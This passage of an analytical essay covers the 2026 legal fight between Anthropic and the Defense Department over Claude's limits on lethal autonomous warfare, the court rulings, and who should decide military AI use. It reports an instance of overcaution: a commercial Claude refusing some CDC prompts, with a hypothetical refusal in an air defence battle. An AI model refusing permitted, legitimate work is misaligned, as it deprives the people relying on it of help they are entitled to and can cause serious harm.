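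Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which defines that risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile" manner in the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

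Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed:

| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Refused to suspend one designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Struck down the other designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the first designation by two votes to one |

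In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the government had retreated from its claim about a "backdoor". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The appeals court majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted a different concern, that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail.

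Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including through subcontractors, but the wider bans are no longer in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

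### Who should decide

The government's argument is about democratic authority. Todd Blanche, then acting for the Justice Department, wrote after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (his post appears in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but makes the practical objection that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is true, a commander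 would have good reason to dislike the arrangement.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. His main argument was that Anthropic, having trained and tested Claude, didn't think it could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray the purpose for which its founders created it, so its objection was partly moral, and test results alone wouldn't settle it.

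In much of the public debate, people confused the government's right to choose its suppliers with its right to punish one. Nobody in the San Francisco case disputed that the department could buy its AI elsewhere. Thayer and Amodei are fairly close on this point, since both would let the two sides stop doing business.

Elected officials have a better claim than a model's maker to decide whether their country should use autonomous weapons, but the maker may know more about how often the model picks the wrong vehicle. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at the hearing in May called the model "a fundamental black box". If a model is too unpredictable for the department to rely on when its maker sets limits, it may also be too unpredictable to choose targets safely without supervision. The department could reply that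 it tests each model before use, which it does, but those tests should also reveal whether a model is likely to refuse orders.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", but he was describing a rival that had just taken his company's place. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

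Hegseth's January order applies to every contract for AI services, so suppliers that have signed since then have presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use". The June memorandum made refusing riskier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, apart from exceptions of up to a year. A purely contractual limit doesn't physically prevent anything, but officials could easily decide that insisting on one goes against the policy.

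### What a supplier's terms add to accountability

An "any lawful use" standard does little to restrict autonomous weapons, because the law of war doesn't ban them as such and Directive 3000.09 is policy that the Defense Department can rewrite. A contract differs from both because neither party can change it alone.

| Rule | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who can change it | Who can check compliance |
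|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | General duties such as distinction and precaution | States, mainly by treaty | Courts and investigators, usually afterwards |
| Directive 3000.09 | Design duties and senior review | The department | Mostly the department |
| "Any lawful use" clause | None beyond the law | Both parties | Mostly the department |
| Anthropic's terms | No lethal autonomous warfare | Both parties | The department, since the company can't see the use |

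The last entry is the main weakness of such terms. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic's policy for military users was purely contractual. The company can't see the department's prompts or enforce the limits technically. The military version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't access them. If an officer connected Claude to a weapon in breach of the contract, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak. It would then have to sue or stop supplying new models, and neither would stop the version already in use.

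A supplier can build limits into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. These limits are harder to ignore than a contract clause, but they can also make the model refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A similar refusal during an air defence battle could lead to deaths.

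Bovens's definition requires a forum to be able to question an actor, and the department reacted badly when Anthropic seemed to question it. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. His memo still listed the questioning among the reasons to consider Anthropic a risk.

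The limit on lethal autonomous warfare also doesn't cover most of the cases that have caused trouble so far. It wouldn't apply to an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a recommended target, because a person formally approves the strike. The reported use of Claude alongside Maven in the Iran campaign seems compatible with the limit for the same reason. To prevent hasty approval, a clause would have to require something like a minimum review time or an independent source for each target, and a software company is poorly placed to write such rules.

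The terms are most useful as a written warning. On Matthias's principle, a user who goes against a machine's manual is responsible for the results. Amodei told the department by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If officials used it for that anyway and it killed the wrong people, they could hardly claim they hadn't been warned, and a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness would have evidence that was missing in the case of the four loggers. The warning has this effect even if the department rejects the clause, provided someone outside the department eventually reads it. The public learned what Amodei's emails said because Anthropic went to court. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" and keeps its doubts to itself leaves no such record.
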